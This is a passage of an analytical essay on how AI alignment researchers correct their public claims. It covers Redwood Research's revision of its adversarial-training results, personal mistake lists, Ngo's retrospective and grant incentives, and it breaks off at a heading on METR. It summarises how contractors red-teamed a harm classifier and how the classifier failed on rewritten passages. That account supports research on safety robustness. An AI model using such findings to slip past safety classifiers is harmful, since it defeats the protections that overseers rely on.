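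A second check raised doubts about whether the classifier had learned much from the adversarial examples. The team tested it on rewritten passages held out of training, using an ordinary 50% cutoff instead of the strict threshold. It classified more than 99% of them as harmless, even though human labelers had found injuries in most passages of this kind.

In the follow-up, the team also reinterpreted the one clear success. They suspected that much of the apparent gain in robustness came from the classifier recognizing telltale signs of the contractors' attacks. It could learn to flag more passages written in that style without getting better at detecting injuries elsewhere. If so, the increase from 13 to 26 minutes was real, but it was weak evidence that the classifier would withstand a different kind of attacker.

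Finally, the team acknowledged that the tone of the announcement had been too positive for such weak results. "We regret giving a misleading impression of how much we accomplished," they wrote. They added a note saying so to the top of the original post, with a link to the follow-up. They added a second note to a section on conceptual questions, saying they no longer fully stood by it. That section had argued, for example, that it was enough to filter a model's outputs without retraining the model itself.

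### Why the team did not call it a negative result

Even after admitting all this, the team explicitly declined to conclude that adversarial training doesn't work for this purpose, because they thought their own choices could explain the failure. The classifier was small, and it often missed injuries simply because of poor reading comprehension. The contractors had an incentive to write borderline examples. The team also retrained the classifier only once while collecting examples with the final version of the tool, so contractors could keep using the same few tricks.

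This is a reasonable objection to a strong negative conclusion. To show that a method fails, researchers have to give it a fair trial, and Redwood's researchers said they had made a lot of mistakes. They did conclude, more narrowly, that nobody should expect to achieve this kind of robustness easily.

The same reasoning also let the team keep its research agenda. The follow-up still described adversarial training as one of the most promising ways to prevent rare catastrophic failures, and the team planned to keep working on it. Almost any failed experiment has flaws that researchers can blame, so this kind of explanation is much more useful if somebody then fixes the flaws and tries again. Redwood chose not to do so on this task. When a reader asked why the project had ended, dmz replied that making the changes would basically mean starting from scratch, and that the team expected to learn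 faster from simpler problems. That may have been a sensible use of their time, but it left open whether the method or its execution caused the failure.

### What changed in the paper

Redwood also revised the preprint. The changes mostly concern a comparison missing from the announcement, between contractors with the tool and those without it.

| Measurement | May 2022 | After the further experiments |
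|---|---|---|
| Speed-up from the tool | About 10 times, in an informal experiment | About 2 times for the contractors' mostly borderline examples |
| Time to fool the classifier with the tool, before and after adversarial training | 13 and 26 minutes | 13 and 26 minutes |
| Time without the tool, before and after adversarial training | Not reported | 20 and 44 minutes |

The tool's claimed benefit fell by a factor of five. Against the original classifier, contractors needed 20 minutes without the tool and 13 with it, so the tool made them only about one and a half times as fast. Redwood's researchers still believed that it helped more with blatant examples, but they described this as an impression they had not measured.

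The claim about adversarial training held up better. When the contractors worked without the tool, adversarial training made their task take 2.2 times as long (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 3.5), so the doubling did not depend on the tool. Redwood also disclosed in the revised discussion that its own researchers could construct more blatant failures than the contractors had.

The paper contains much less of an admission than the forum posts. In both the May version and the later one, Ziegler and colleagues state that their techniques improved robustness to attack without affecting reliability on ordinary inputs. This is accurate, but someone who reads only the paper sees the smaller numbers without learning that the team regretted the impression it had given. The paper also passed peer review and appeared in the main conference track of NeurIPS 2022, where Ziegler and colleagues presented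 it as a contribution to high-stakes reliability.

ML Anthology, an online index of machine learning papers, lists Ziegler's *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022) with an abstract that claims a "tripling" of the time needed without the tool. The best estimate in the revised paper is closer to a doubling, though the confidence interval includes a tripling.

### Why this revision was cheap, and what came before it

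The correction took Redwood little time, so T in the author's sum was low. Redwood could edit the announcement without asking anyone, and it still had the classifier, the tool and people who knew how to use them. Because it was withdrawing an interpretation of its results and not the results themselves, it didn't need the certainty that took Pamela Ronald's group 18 months to reach. The follow-up labeled one section a quick analysis and another informed speculation. A journal would be unlikely to print a correction on those terms. Being able to publish one anyway is the main way informal publishing helps with the most common reason for silence in the survey.

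The loss from the admission, A, was probably low too. The main figures in the announcement were correct, and the team had labeled the tenfold estimate as informal from the start, so readers had little reason to suspect dishonesty. The team was also able to present the failure as a lesson for its next project.

Some of the other obstacles never existed in this case. All 12 authors were listed under Redwood, so they could settle the wording among colleagues, and the follow-up was written on behalf of the team without singling anyone out. That would be harder for a student whose coauthor is a supervisor at another institution. The Redwood authors also couldn't tell themselves that nobody had noticed the claim, because readers had been asking about it in public.

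The commenter's question and Ziegler's concession appeared months before the team changed its account. In the follow-up, the team thanks four people for detailed feedback, including Oliver Habryka, apparently the commenter Ziegler calls "Oli". This sequence doesn't prove that the outside criticism caused the revision. The team may have reached the same view through its own experiments, and reviewers at NeurIPS may have asked for some of the new measurements. But by September, the team could no longer keep the main weakness hidden by staying silent, because Redwood had published the figures that exposed it and a reader had done the arithmetic.

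The case is therefore only partly comparable to that of Schmukle, who revealed analyses that no reader could have known about. The nearest equivalents in Redwood's follow-up are the 99% failure on the rewritten passages and the smaller estimate for the tool. The comments had given the team a reason to re-examine the tool, but only the team knew the results, and it could have answered its critics without publishing either number.

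## Do community norms that praise changing one's mind produce better corrections?

Redwood published two numbers that weakened its own claim and that no outsider could have demanded. It may have done so partly because its researchers were publishing on LessWrong. If authors can count on users there to praise a change of mind, G (the credit for a correction) goes up and A (the loss from admitting the error) goes down. But people can also earn that praise by looking open-minded, even if their corrections are wrong or concern less important claims.

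### What the norm asks for

The norm goes back to LessWrong's founding essays. In 2007, Eliezer Yudkowsky, the site's founder and one of the first people to work on AI alignment, urged readers to say "oops" as soon as they realized they were wrong. He warned against admitting a large mistake in small steps, because someone who admits only what each new fact forces them to can keep defending the rest for years.

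Some writers keep a permanent record of their errors. Scott Alexander, a blogger popular with LessWrong users, has a page called *Mistakes*, which had reached entry 57 by December 2023. He leaves out small slips and failed predictions, and lists only cases where someone convinced him that he was fundamentally wrong about a major part of a post. He offers the page as "an aid for anyone trying to assess my credibility later".

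When Alexander published an unusual theory about how housing density affects prices, he also challenged readers to argue him out of it. In a poll, only 20% of readers ended up agreeing with the theory, including 5% of those with advanced economics degrees, and he mostly gave it up.

In 19 of the 24 entries dated 2021 to 2023, Alexander credits a reader, a friend or an outside critic with finding the problem or changing his mind. His rule for the page partly explains this, but so does the size of his audience. An equally open-minded author with few readers would hear about far fewer mistakes, so it is hard to tell how much of the page is due to Alexander's attitude and how much to the likelihood that someone will catch his mistakes.

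### Two revisions by Alex Turner

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, copied the idea and quotes Alexander's statement of purpose at the top of a list of his own mistakes. One entry is a bad forecast of the 2024 US presidential election, a kind of mistake that Alexander leaves off his list. Two other entries are about Turner's research.

The first is about reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that were followed by high reward. Turner spent thousands of hours proving theorems about how such agents tend to behave. The theorems assumed that the agents were optimal, meaning that no other behavior would earn more reward, or that a good enough learning algorithm had trained them. In an entry dated July 2022, he listed as a mistake that he hadn't realized how little the theorems might tell him about the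 systems people actually train.

A simple version of the training rule helps explain the problem. After the system takes action a in situation s, the algorithm changes the network's parameters θ by

Δθ = η · R · ∇ log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the system chooses action a in situation s, and ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction in which to move the parameters to make that choice more likely. The learning rate η sets the size of the step, and the reward R multiplies it, so a reward of 2 strengthens the action twice as much as a reward of 1. The rule doesn't require the system to want reward. Suppose a system is rewarded for reaching cheese in a maze, and the cheese is always in the top right corner. Training may just give it a habit of going to that corner. If someone then moves the cheese, the system may go to the corner anyway and earn nothing.

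Turner's theorems remained valid for agents that met their assumptions, but he had stopped believing that the assumptions were a good guide to trained AI systems. Admitting this lowered the value of years of work, and no error in the proofs forced him to do it. But he also proposed a new thesis that other researchers could build on, that reward is not necessarily what a trained system optimizes. An author who can only report that a method failed has less to offer in place of the old claim.

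The second revision, from January 2025, was of this less rewarding kind. While a language model processes text, its internal activity is a long list of numbers. A steering vector is a second list that researchers add to the first to change the model's behavior, for example to make it friendlier, without rewriting the prompt. Turner discovered, or perhaps rediscovered, the technique in 2023. He thought that a model had learned various modes of behavior and that the situation activated some more than others. If one of them was a truthful mode, a steering vector might activate it more strongly and make the model more truthful in general.

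Turner and his colleagues tested trained steering vectors on two versions of Google's Gemini 1.5 models, using TruthfulQA, a set of questions that can lead models to repeat common misconceptions. On the first version, the vectors raised scores by more than 10% while mostly preserving the models' other abilities. On the second version, instructing the model in the prompt worked much better than it had on the first. The vectors didn't beat prompting, and the team ended the project.

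Turner still thought steering vectors had uses, but raising benchmark scores did not seem to be one of them. He also took the result as slight evidence against his wider theory of how models work, and said he wasn't sure exactly how his beliefs should change. This is more useful to other researchers than a general admission that he was wrong, because they can see which claim failed and which ones he still holds.

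Turner also described noticing himself reach for excuses as the negative results came in. When he asked himself what hurt most, it was losing a bet to Ryan Greenblatt, another alignment researcher. He made himself say aloud that he had been wrong to be excited about this line of research and that Greenblatt had been more right. He found the rest easier after that, because he had already admitted what he was afraid of.

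The bet may have helped as much as the norm. Someone who has bet on a result can't quietly lose interest in it, because someone else is waiting for the answer. In the author's sum, the bet pushes q close to 1 for that claim. But it also gives the author a reason to resist evidence against the claim, as Turner found.

### What the praise is for

Votes on LessWrong posts are hard to interpret as a measure of how well the community rewards revisions. When a revision contains a new idea, as Turner's first one did, readers may be voting for the idea rather than the candor. A correction to a famous claim also starts with a larger audience than a correction to an obscure one.

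Users may also vote for strategic reasons. Richard Ngo, who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, gives an example in *What just happened?* (2026). While rereading an old post by Adam Shimi about the community's reluctance to criticize AI companies, Ngo found that he had given it a strong downvote. He thinks he did so because he feared the alignment community would alienate OpenAI.

Even sincere praise can have bad effects if readers give it for the act of revising without checking whether the revision is right. The invented forum author from earlier has readers who do check, so G is 2, qE is 3, and T + A is 3. Suppose this author is no longer sure of the error and thinks the claim is wrong with probability p. If readers give credit only for corrections that turn out to be right, revising is worth 2p − 3 on average and silence is worth −3p, so the author does better by revising when p is above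 0.6.

If readers praise every revision, right or wrong, revising is worth 2 − 3 = −1. The author then does better by revising whenever p is above one third, and so will withdraw some claims that are probably true. If leaving the claim unrevised also means weeks of unpleasant argument, which lowers the value of that choice by 1 to −3p − 1, the author does better by retracting whenever p is above zero.

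A retraction from 2022 may be a real case of this. A forum post urged leaders of the effective altruism movement to raise the alarm about short timelines, meaning that very powerful AI might be only a few years away. Its author retracted it after pushback. Three years later, one reader argued that the post had been right and that people who disagreed with it had lost their bets. The reader pointed out that OpenAI released ChatGPT a month after the retraction, and argued that the movement would plausibly be better off if it had started talking publicly about short timelines then.

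The record is more mixed than that. Another reader checked the terms of a related bet and found that AI systems had met the benchmark and mathematics conditions, but not the two real-world conditions. It is also unclear whether the pushback caused the retraction, since the author may have found the counterarguments convincing. And a forecast can be reasonable and still turn out wrong, or be right by luck. Alexander makes this point about his own estimate of a 60% chance that the drug fluvoxamine treated COVID. Later studies found that it didn't, and he listed the case while saying it wasn't exactly a mistake.

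The post also combined a forecast with a call to action, and a reader could accept one without the other. One commenter agreed with the update about AI progress but objected that the post proposed no concrete action. An author responding to that objection can drop the call to action and keep the forecast. Retracting the whole post withdraws both, and later readers can't tell which one the author changed their mind about.

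Alexander has also retracted something he later decided was true. In 2022 he apologized to Michael Shellenberger, a candidate for governor of California, for misdescribing his views on addiction treatment and on institutionalizing mentally ill people. Shellenberger had rejected the description. A year later, after reading Shellenberger's book, Alexander concluded that his description had been right. He added a dated note saying he should not have listed it as a mistake. Because he kept the entry instead of deleting it, readers can see both judgments.

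### Small corrections and large ones

Yudkowsky's warning about small concessions also applies to people who follow the norm. An author can correct many details and earn a reputation for candor while leaving the main claim unchanged.

One of the longest entries on Alexander's page raises this possibility. In 2021 he had criticized the US drug regulator, the FDA, for delaying approval of a fish-oil-based nutritional solution for babies. Two days later he published a fuller account, and these were among the changes:

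| Point | First version | Corrected version |
|---|---|---|
| What the fish oil did | Helped the nervous system develop | Prevented liver damage |
| Babies who died because of the delay | Thousands | Probably at least a few dozen |
| Length of the delay | About 20 years | About 5 years, some of it not the FDA's fault |

Alexander still called the delay outrageous and an argument for reform. The journalist Kevin Drum and others thought he was correcting minor details to avoid giving up the conclusion. Alexander replied that the FDA had followed its procedures but the system as a whole was flawed. He notes on the page that some commenters he trusts still think he made a bigger mistake than he admits.

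Both sides have a point. A few dozen deaths may well justify reform, and nobody has to abandon a conclusion because some of the evidence for it was exaggerated. But the estimate of deaths fell from thousands to a few dozen, and a reader persuaded by the first number would reasonably want to know how much less confident Alexander had become. The list of errors doesn't include that, although it is the most important part of the revision for a reader deciding whether to trust the conclusion.

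Some of Alexander's entries barely count as corrections. In one, he says he was wrong in 2014 to suggest that Senator Elizabeth Warren was smart and good, because events had shown her to be "dumb and bad". This is a political insult phrased as an apology, and he loses nothing by admitting the error.

### Who can afford to be candid

Alexander has a large and loyal readership, and Turner was an established researcher when he wrote his list, so one more error does little to change what readers think of either of them. A newcomer with a single well-known post doesn't have that protection, and in other sciences the people who stopped publishing after a retraction were mostly beginners. In surveys, people judge imagined admissions of error kindly, but this doesn't show what happens to a real applicant whose only result has just failed.

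Ngo raises a similar concern in *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, where he discusses a job offer that was rescinded in a dispute over political opinions. He says he won't be less vocal himself, but that such events make it risky for younger and less wealthy researchers to "pursue the truth wherever it leads them". Admitting a failed experiment is much less inflammatory than expressing a political opinion, so the risk is probably smaller. But in both cases people with money and a reputation risk the least by speaking, and newcomers who copy them may be taking a larger risk than they realize.

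### A retrospective on the whole field

The revisions discussed so far all concern single claims or projects. In August 2026, Ngo began publishing a five-part retrospective on LessWrong. He argues that the alignment community is doing very badly at learning from the past decade and at holding anyone accountable, even though he considers its members unusually earnest about their effect on the world. If he is right, a community that is good at small updates can still be bad at large ones.

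Ngo's main example in *What just happened?* is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and the model is trained towards the ones they prefer. Alignment researchers at several companies developed it, partly as a step towards supervising more capable systems. Ngo argues that RLHF also helped make chatbots usable, and that alignment researchers sped up AI progress as a result, even though the field had planned to advance alignment faster than capabilities. He thinks almost none of the most influential people have publicly examined their part in this.

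Paul Christiano, a central figure in this work, is a partial exception because he published a retrospective on RLHF. Ngo gives him some credit for that but finds its arguments defensive. Christiano thought ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it only to imitate good dialogues. In response, Ngo cites an OpenAI result in which human raters preferred a model trained with RLHF to one more than 100 times larger trained without it. In a footnote, he reports Beth Barnes's objection that the smaller model was probably overfitted to those raters, which he finds plausible but says doesn't change his point much. A critic could say about this footnote what Drum said about Alexander's corrections.

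Ngo wants people to say in advance which beliefs their major decisions depend on, and later to acknowledge publicly if those beliefs turn out wrong or say that the decision now rests on something else. He isn't asking for a tribunal. He prefers that individuals do this, because no particular person is accountable for a group statement. He thinks others should consider a person's willingness to have such conversations when deciding whom to work for or fund. Under the present norm, authors who revise a claim get praise. Ngo would also have people count silence against someone, even if nobody has proved that person wrong.

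He thinks another community norm works against this. Members try hard to assume that others are honest and merely mistaken, and he argues that this charity, together with fear of criticizing powerful people, kept them from saying openly who was rationalizing or lying. Charity lowers A because readers forgive an honest admission, but it can also lower qE if readers make excuses for people who admit nothing.

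Ngo soon had to apply his own standard. He had not shown the series to most of the people in it before posting, and in the second part he accused Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, of having been unwilling to hold back a paper on how language models improve with scale. He later added a note beside the sentence retracting the claim because of new evidence, and left the original words in place. The correction was quick and easy to find, but he might have avoided publishing the accusation if he had asked first.

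### The replies

Jan Kulveit, of the Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague, replied that people get almost no credit for steps they don't take. In early 2023 his group discussed several ways to make language models more capable and chose not to publish them. Few people could admire that decision because it wasn't widely known. He contrasted this with Daniel Kokotajlo, whom Ngo praises for integrity and who became widely known after leaving OpenAI and warning about its risks. Kulveit suggested that someone with even better judgment would never have joined, and would have had trouble getting noticed.

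The same problem affects research claims. Readers can praise a researcher who announces a result and later withdraws it, because they see the change of mind. If the researcher instead runs one more baseline and never makes the claim, no correction is needed, but readers see nothing to praise. Ngo argued that groups that learn to reward such restraint will achieve more in the long run, even if they stay smaller.

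Another commenter complained that early employees of AI companies get more respect than people who stayed away, and said that no longer inviting them to give talks would be better than nothing. Someone else proposed that these employees first give a round of talks about what had led them astray. Oliver Habryka disagreed that they get more respect, saying that in his own circle, having worked at such a company badly hurts a person's reputation. So even within this small field, people may react very differently to the same admission.

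Kulveit also argued that people rarely decide to do harm for money or status. Instead, their beliefs shift until whatever brings them those rewards seems acceptable or even helpful. This is a serious difficulty for any norm of admitting error, because authors weigh whether to admit an error only once they believe their claim is wrong. If incentives prevent that belief from forming, they can sincerely support the norm and still see no error to admit.

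Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's team on supervising advanced AI systems, gave the most detailed response from someone whose work the series criticizes. He accepted that he was following a policy similar to Christiano's and said that he should change it if it had made things worse. One common argument for speeding up AI work is that using up easy improvements early would prevent a sudden jump later. Marks conceded that this argument looked bad or half-baked in retrospect.

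But Marks wanted a fuller accounting before he would accept the main charge. He thought Ngo had counted the ways alignment research sped up AI while treating its benefits as close to zero. He argued that AI systems could have been more inclined to cause havoc, or could have lacked the written reasoning that people can now monitor. Ngo agreed that many things had gone better than expected, but attributed most of that to luck. He declined to attempt the accounting because he didn't think anyone could reliably work out what would have happened otherwise.

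Marks had in effect done what Ngo asks of people by publicly naming the belief his career depends on. Turner could do the same with steering vectors and get an answer within months, because he and Greenblatt could both see whether the vectors beat the baseline. Marks and Ngo have no comparable test for whether the research did more harm than good. They ended by agreeing to talk in person, and neither had changed his mind on that question.

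## Does competition for funding discourage researchers from revising claims?

Marks could concede a point about his career without worrying about his next grant, because he has a job at Anthropic. Much of the alignment research outside AI companies depends on grants, and every grant runs out. The argument that this discourages public revision has four steps:

1. There is too little grant money for everyone who wants it, so applicants can lose by looking slightly worse than their rivals.
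2. Funders judge an applicant's promise partly by past results.
3. Authors who publicly revise a claim look less promising.
4. Authors who expect this delay the revision, or soften it, until the funder has decided.

If the argument is right, lost funding belongs in A, the loss from admitting the error, and it could easily be the largest part.

### How scarce grants are

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs a grant program called the Alignment Project. According to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, a success rate of at most 7.5%. The program has £27m, including £5.6m from OpenAI, and a second round is planned.

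About seven in eight applicants were rejected before they could write a full proposal, while 59% of those shortlisted received funding. Shortlisted applicants worked on their plans with the institute's staff, and expert reviewers then read the full proposals in depth. An applicant who had withdrawn a claim could explain why at that stage. But in the first round, staff had 800 applications to get through, and a withdrawn claim might be the only thing they remembered about an applicant.

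Money is much less scarce for a few organizations. The research group Timaeus started in August 2023 with $143,000 from four grantmakers on Manifund, an online funding platform. It later merged with Resolution, which received $160 million from the foundation Coefficient Giving. *Regranting in 2026*, in which Manifund promotes its own program, calls this Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant ever. The grant is several times the Alignment Project's budget. If a promising start can lead to that much money, a young group may fear that an early revision will cost it far more than next year's salaries.

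### What funders look at

UK AISI assessed applications for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and team capability. Past results presumably count towards team capability, but a record of catching one's own mistakes could too. Applicants have to guess which of the two reviewers will care about more.

Coefficient Giving usually finds grantees through its own research rather than through applications, according to *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest for funders and people seeking funding. It made 226 AI safety grants in 2025, averaging about $1.8 million. Its grantees need a particular grantmaker to think well of them, rather than having to stand out among 800 applicants. That probably makes their past work more important. It also gives them a better chance of being judged fairly, because a grantmaker who knows the field can tell a careful report of failure from careless research.

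Good results don't guarantee a renewal. Apart Research, a nonprofit, was confident that the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants to individuals and new projects, would support it again, but the fund declined. In *Why is Apart Research suddenly in dire need of funding*, Apart says it had outperformed its last grant and had failed to realize that the fund was short of money. If the grantee's own account is correct, renewal can depend heavily on factors unrelated to the research, and researchers who blame a lost grant on their candor will sometimes be wrong.

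Even a small effect on renewal could make an author wait, though. Suppose, on the invented scale from earlier, that a renewal is worth 40, the funder will decide in three months, and revising now would lower the chance of renewal from 60% to 50%. Revising now then carries an expected loss of 4. The only risk in waiting is that someone else exposes the error in the meantime. If that risk is 5% and exposure would mean a loss of 10, the expected loss from waiting is 0.5. Once the funder has decided, the author can revise without the extra loss of 4.

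On these numbers, competition for grants leads researchers to delay revisions more than to stay silent permanently. But delay can waste readers' time. If ten people are relying on the false result, a three-month delay uses up two and a half years of their combined labor. An author whose grants last only a year will also soon face another funding decision, which could be a reason to delay again.

A funder could change this by asking every applicant which of their published claims they no longer believe. An author who wanted to stay silent would then have to lie to the funder, which is much riskier than not writing a post.

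### One funder with most of the money

The funder bulletin includes these estimates for the largest philanthropic funders of AI safety:

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400M | $1B |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $350M |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $30M |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M |
| Coefficient Giving's share of all listed funders | Nearly three quarters | About 56% |

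The shares in the last row are calculated from the bulletin's full list. Many of the figures are best guesses, some money is counted twice, and the list leaves out governments and AI companies' own safety teams, but no plausible correction would change which funder is largest. If the forecast is right, Coefficient Giving will spend about as much on AI safety in 2026 as it directed to all causes in 2025, which its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) puts at just over $1 billion. Its share would still fall, because other funders are growing faster.

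Lewars (2026), in *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, argues that grantees depend too much on Coefficient Giving. If it drops them, often nobody else could become their main funder, so one program officer's uncertain judgment can decide whether they survive. He has been in strategy meetings where people asked, "what will Coefficient Giving think of that?" Lewars runs an advisory firm for donors and manages a global health fund, and he tells readers to discount his view because he would benefit if donors took his advice. The meetings may also have been about causes other than AI, but a grantee could easily ask the same question about a draft post admitting that their last project failed.

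Some organizations have spread the risk by raising money from several funders. The nonprofit research group FAR.AI announced in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) that its 2025 commitments came from funders including the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Schmidt Sciences. Coefficient Giving was a principal supporter here too.

A dominant funder also has more reason than anyone else to want corrections, because it pays most of the readers whose time they save. Authors gain little from that saved time. In the earlier example, ten people each stood to waste six months. If one foundation pays seven of them, a prompt correction saves it three and a half years of salary. If seven foundations each pay one, each saves only six months of salary and has little reason to spend time encouraging authors to come forward.

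The large funder also deals with the same people repeatedly, so it can remember that someone reported a failure early and treat that person's next positive result as more credible. An author who applies to a new funder every time can't build this trust, and a funder that knows little about an applicant has to rely on the visible record.

Coefficient Giving may not reward candor in practice. Its grantmakers have little time to read corrections and judge whether they are good, and the person who recommended the original grant may not want to hear that the agenda failed. The funder can also get most of the benefit of a correction privately. A close relationship with a funder makes private candor easier but doesn't necessarily lead to a public revision. If a grantee emails a program officer that a method doesn't work, the program officer can stop funding similar projects, but researchers with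 other sources of money will keep using the method.

### Redwood's grants before and after its revision

Redwood's main funder was Open Philanthropy, which was renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025. It first supported Redwood in 2021, with four grants totaling $9.42 million, and in August 2022 it recommended another $10.7 million over 18 months. A month later, Redwood admitted that its announcement about adversarial training had given a misleading impression.

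The public record only weakly supports the suspicion, based on the timing, that Redwood waited for the money. Ziegler had publicly acknowledged the weak results by the end of August. The funder, Open Philanthropy, also had other ways of finding out, since one of its co-chief executives sat on Redwood's board and many of its staff worked from Constellation, an office that Redwood ran. Redwood probably couldn't have hidden the results from Open Philanthropy for long, so it had little to gain by hiding them from everyone else.

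Open Philanthropy later gave Redwood another $5.3 million in general support, presumably after March 2023, since tallies of Redwood's funding at the end of that month counted only the two earlier rounds. This was about half the size of the August 2022 grant, but about a third of that grant had gone to the office, which received its own $3 million in June 2023, according to Open Philanthropy's *Constellation — Coworking Space*. Without the office, the August 2022 grant provided roughly $7.1 million over 18 months, or $4.8 million a year. Redwood's annual support therefore rose slightly if the later grant covered one year, but fell to about $3.5 million if it covered 18 months.

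The funder did not abandon Redwood after Redwood's frank public admission. This one case can't show whether the admission reduced Redwood's funding, because nobody knows what it would have received if it had kept quiet. Redwood's circumstances had also changed in the meantime. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX had collapsed, and its charitable fund never paid Redwood a promised $6.6 million. Redwood had lost about ten people and was moving to different research. It may also have been unusually safe from losing support because a leader of its main funder sat on its board, which is true of few grantees.

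Redwood also changed its mind about something else in the same months, and published much less about it. Buck Shlegeris, then Redwood's chief technology officer, and Ryan Greenblatt, the researcher who won the bet with Turner, describe it in *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*. In late 2022, they were working on interpretability, which tries to explain what happens inside a model. Redwood had developed a way to score such explanations, and when the team applied it to existing ones, the scores were unimpressive.

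Greenblatt was meanwhile trying to find out how very small language models decide whether the next word is "is" or "was". He found many small rules and adjustments, with no simple way to describe them. By December, while Redwood was running an interpretability bootcamp, Shlegeris was wondering whether the whole approach made sense. Most of Greenblatt's interpretability work was never published.

Redwood had the same funder throughout, so it is hard to attribute this difference to the funder. A better explanation may be that Redwood had made a specific public claim about adversarial training and readers had questioned it, whereas hardly anyone outside Redwood was waiting to hear about "is" and "was". Outside critics of Redwood also estimated that writing up research takes perhaps 10% to 20% of the time spent on a project, and thought Redwood was reluctant to spend that time on work meant mainly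 to guide its own plans.

### The critique of 2023

Anonymous critics published a long assessment of Redwood on the EA Forum at the end of March 2023, after showing Redwood a draft. They argued that Redwood had produced too little for its money and had too few senior machine learning researchers, and that its closeness to Open Philanthropy might have prevented an unbiased evaluation. They thought it could have done the same research for $4 million to $8 million over two years.

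Redwood's critics quoted its September revision when arguing that it had received too much money. Redwood had admitted falling well short of its target, and they called the failure "wholly unsurprising", since hundreds or even thousands of researchers had spent almost a decade trying to defend models against adversarial examples without much success. They thought a more thorough literature review could have saved considerable time and money. Anyone at a grant-funded organization who read this would have noticed that Redwood's candid admission was being used against it six months after it was published.

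The replies were more favorable. Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor who had advised Redwood, objected that people could call any ambitious project obviously doomed once it had failed. He thought Redwood had picked a good problem but executed it badly, in particular by taking too long to notice that its approach wasn't working. The critics agreed about the choice of problem and clarified their text. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, said many others had already done similar work with language models, but he was happy Redwood had looked into it.

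Nate Thomas, then Redwood's chief executive, disagreed with parts of the critique but accepted that output was too low. He attributed this in substantial part to how Redwood was organized and managed. A reader who had never heard of Redwood praised his answer as humble and open. The critics also credited Redwood with dropping agendas that weren't working, which they said many organizations, especially academic laboratories, fail to do.

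In the same discussion, Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, doubted that Open Philanthropy would have given much more to other groups if Redwood hadn't existed, because it had plenty of money and too few people to evaluate grants. Steinhardt replied that Redwood had used up evaluators' time as well. An Open Philanthropy grantmaker then explained that she had been slow to contact academics Steinhardt had recommended because she was busy with applications from people who had lost their FTX funding. If they are right, the largest funder was short of evaluators' time, and a researcher whose revision takes an hour to understand properly has to compete for that time.

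### Competition without any dishonesty

The argument so far assumes that authors know about an error and decide when to admit it, but competition can also reduce the number of authors who ever discover their errors. *The Natural Selection of Bad Science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016) uses a computer model of competing laboratories in science generally to show how this can happen.

Each laboratory in the model tests hypotheses, of which only one in ten is true. Laboratories differ in the effort e they put into being careful. More effort means fewer false positives but also fewer studies. If W is the chance of detecting a true effect, the chance that a false hypothesis tests positive is

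α = W / (1 + (1 − W)e)

and the chance of starting a new study in each round is

h = 1 − 0.2 log₁₀ e

New positive results earn a laboratory credit. From time to time an old laboratory closes, and one with a lot of credit founds a new one that inherits its methods, with small random changes. With W set at 0.8, the formulas give these results for a careful and a hasty laboratory over 100 rounds:

| | Careful (e = 75) | Hasty (e = 1) |
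|---|---|---|
| Studies | 62.5 | 100 |
| True positives | 5 | 8 |
| False positives | 2.8 | 60 |
| Share of positives that are false | 36% | 88% |

The hasty laboratory has almost nine times as many positive results, so its methods spread. Nobody in the model cheats or tries to do bad research. Smaldino and McElreath also let laboratories repeat each other's studies, and penalized the original laboratory for a failed replication far more than they rewarded a new result. This slowed the decline in quality but didn't stop it.

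The laboratories never withdraw their own results, but if the careful laboratory found and withdrew all its false positives, it would have 5 results left against its rival's 68.

The model depends on funders or employers who count positive results and can't tell which are true. This is only partly realistic for alignment research. The UK program's criteria don't include a count of papers, and an expert grantmaker can read the work. But people still sometimes count papers. Redwood's critics compared it with a Berkeley robotics laboratory that had published 30 papers in a year, although they considered only five of them comparable in quality to Redwood's.

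The model also applies only if successful methods have time to spread, and alignment research changes quickly. Redwood was founded in 2021 and had already changed its research agenda several times by early 2023, so a bad method may fall out of use before many laboratories can inherit it. But the growth of Timaeus shows that a successful group can expand quickly. This is good for the field if the group's early results were sound. However, a funder that mistook an exciting false positive for a sound result could spread bad methods just as fast, and they would spread further if it controlled more of the field's money.

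### Short fellowships and permanent jobs

Much of the pressure falls on people with very little time. Suppose a fellow has three months to produce a result and will then use it to apply for jobs or a grant. If writing up takes 10% to 20% of the project, it will fill one to two and a half weeks. A fellow who discovers a serious flaw in week ten can't rerun everything and still have something to show. If the flaw turns up after the fellowship, they may no longer have access to the computers and mentor they need to check it. Credit for a correction would come too late to help with the applications, while the loss would be immediate.

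Permanent staff can spread the damage from a revision over several projects, and they keep their salary when one result fails. Redwood's researchers had this advantage when they wrote the September revision. But a revision that ends an agenda can threaten permanent jobs too. According to the 2023 critique, at least two changes of direction at Redwood each led to several people losing their jobs. The leaders who decide whether to admit that an agenda has failed may keep their positions, while the junior colleagues they hired to work on it have to look for new ones.

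## What does an organization gain or lose by revising its own claims?

An employee who finds an error in an organization's claim usually can't announce it alone, because coauthors, a manager and perhaps a communications team have to agree first. If five people must approve a correction, and each is 90% likely to do so independently of the others, the chance that all five approve is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so about two in five corrections would fail even if no one were dishonest.

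An employee who argues for a correction loses time and goodwill, while any gain in reputation goes mostly to the organization. Publishing under the organization's name does give the employee some protection, as it did when Redwood published its follow-up on behalf of the whole team. But admitting the mistake then hurts the organization's reputation, and so partly the reputations of colleagues who had nothing to do with it.

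The size of that loss depends on how the organization uses the claim. A company may have cited it at a product launch, and a nonprofit may have based a policy position or donor appeal on it. An organization that publishes measurements has little to offer if people don't believe them.

### METR's mistake

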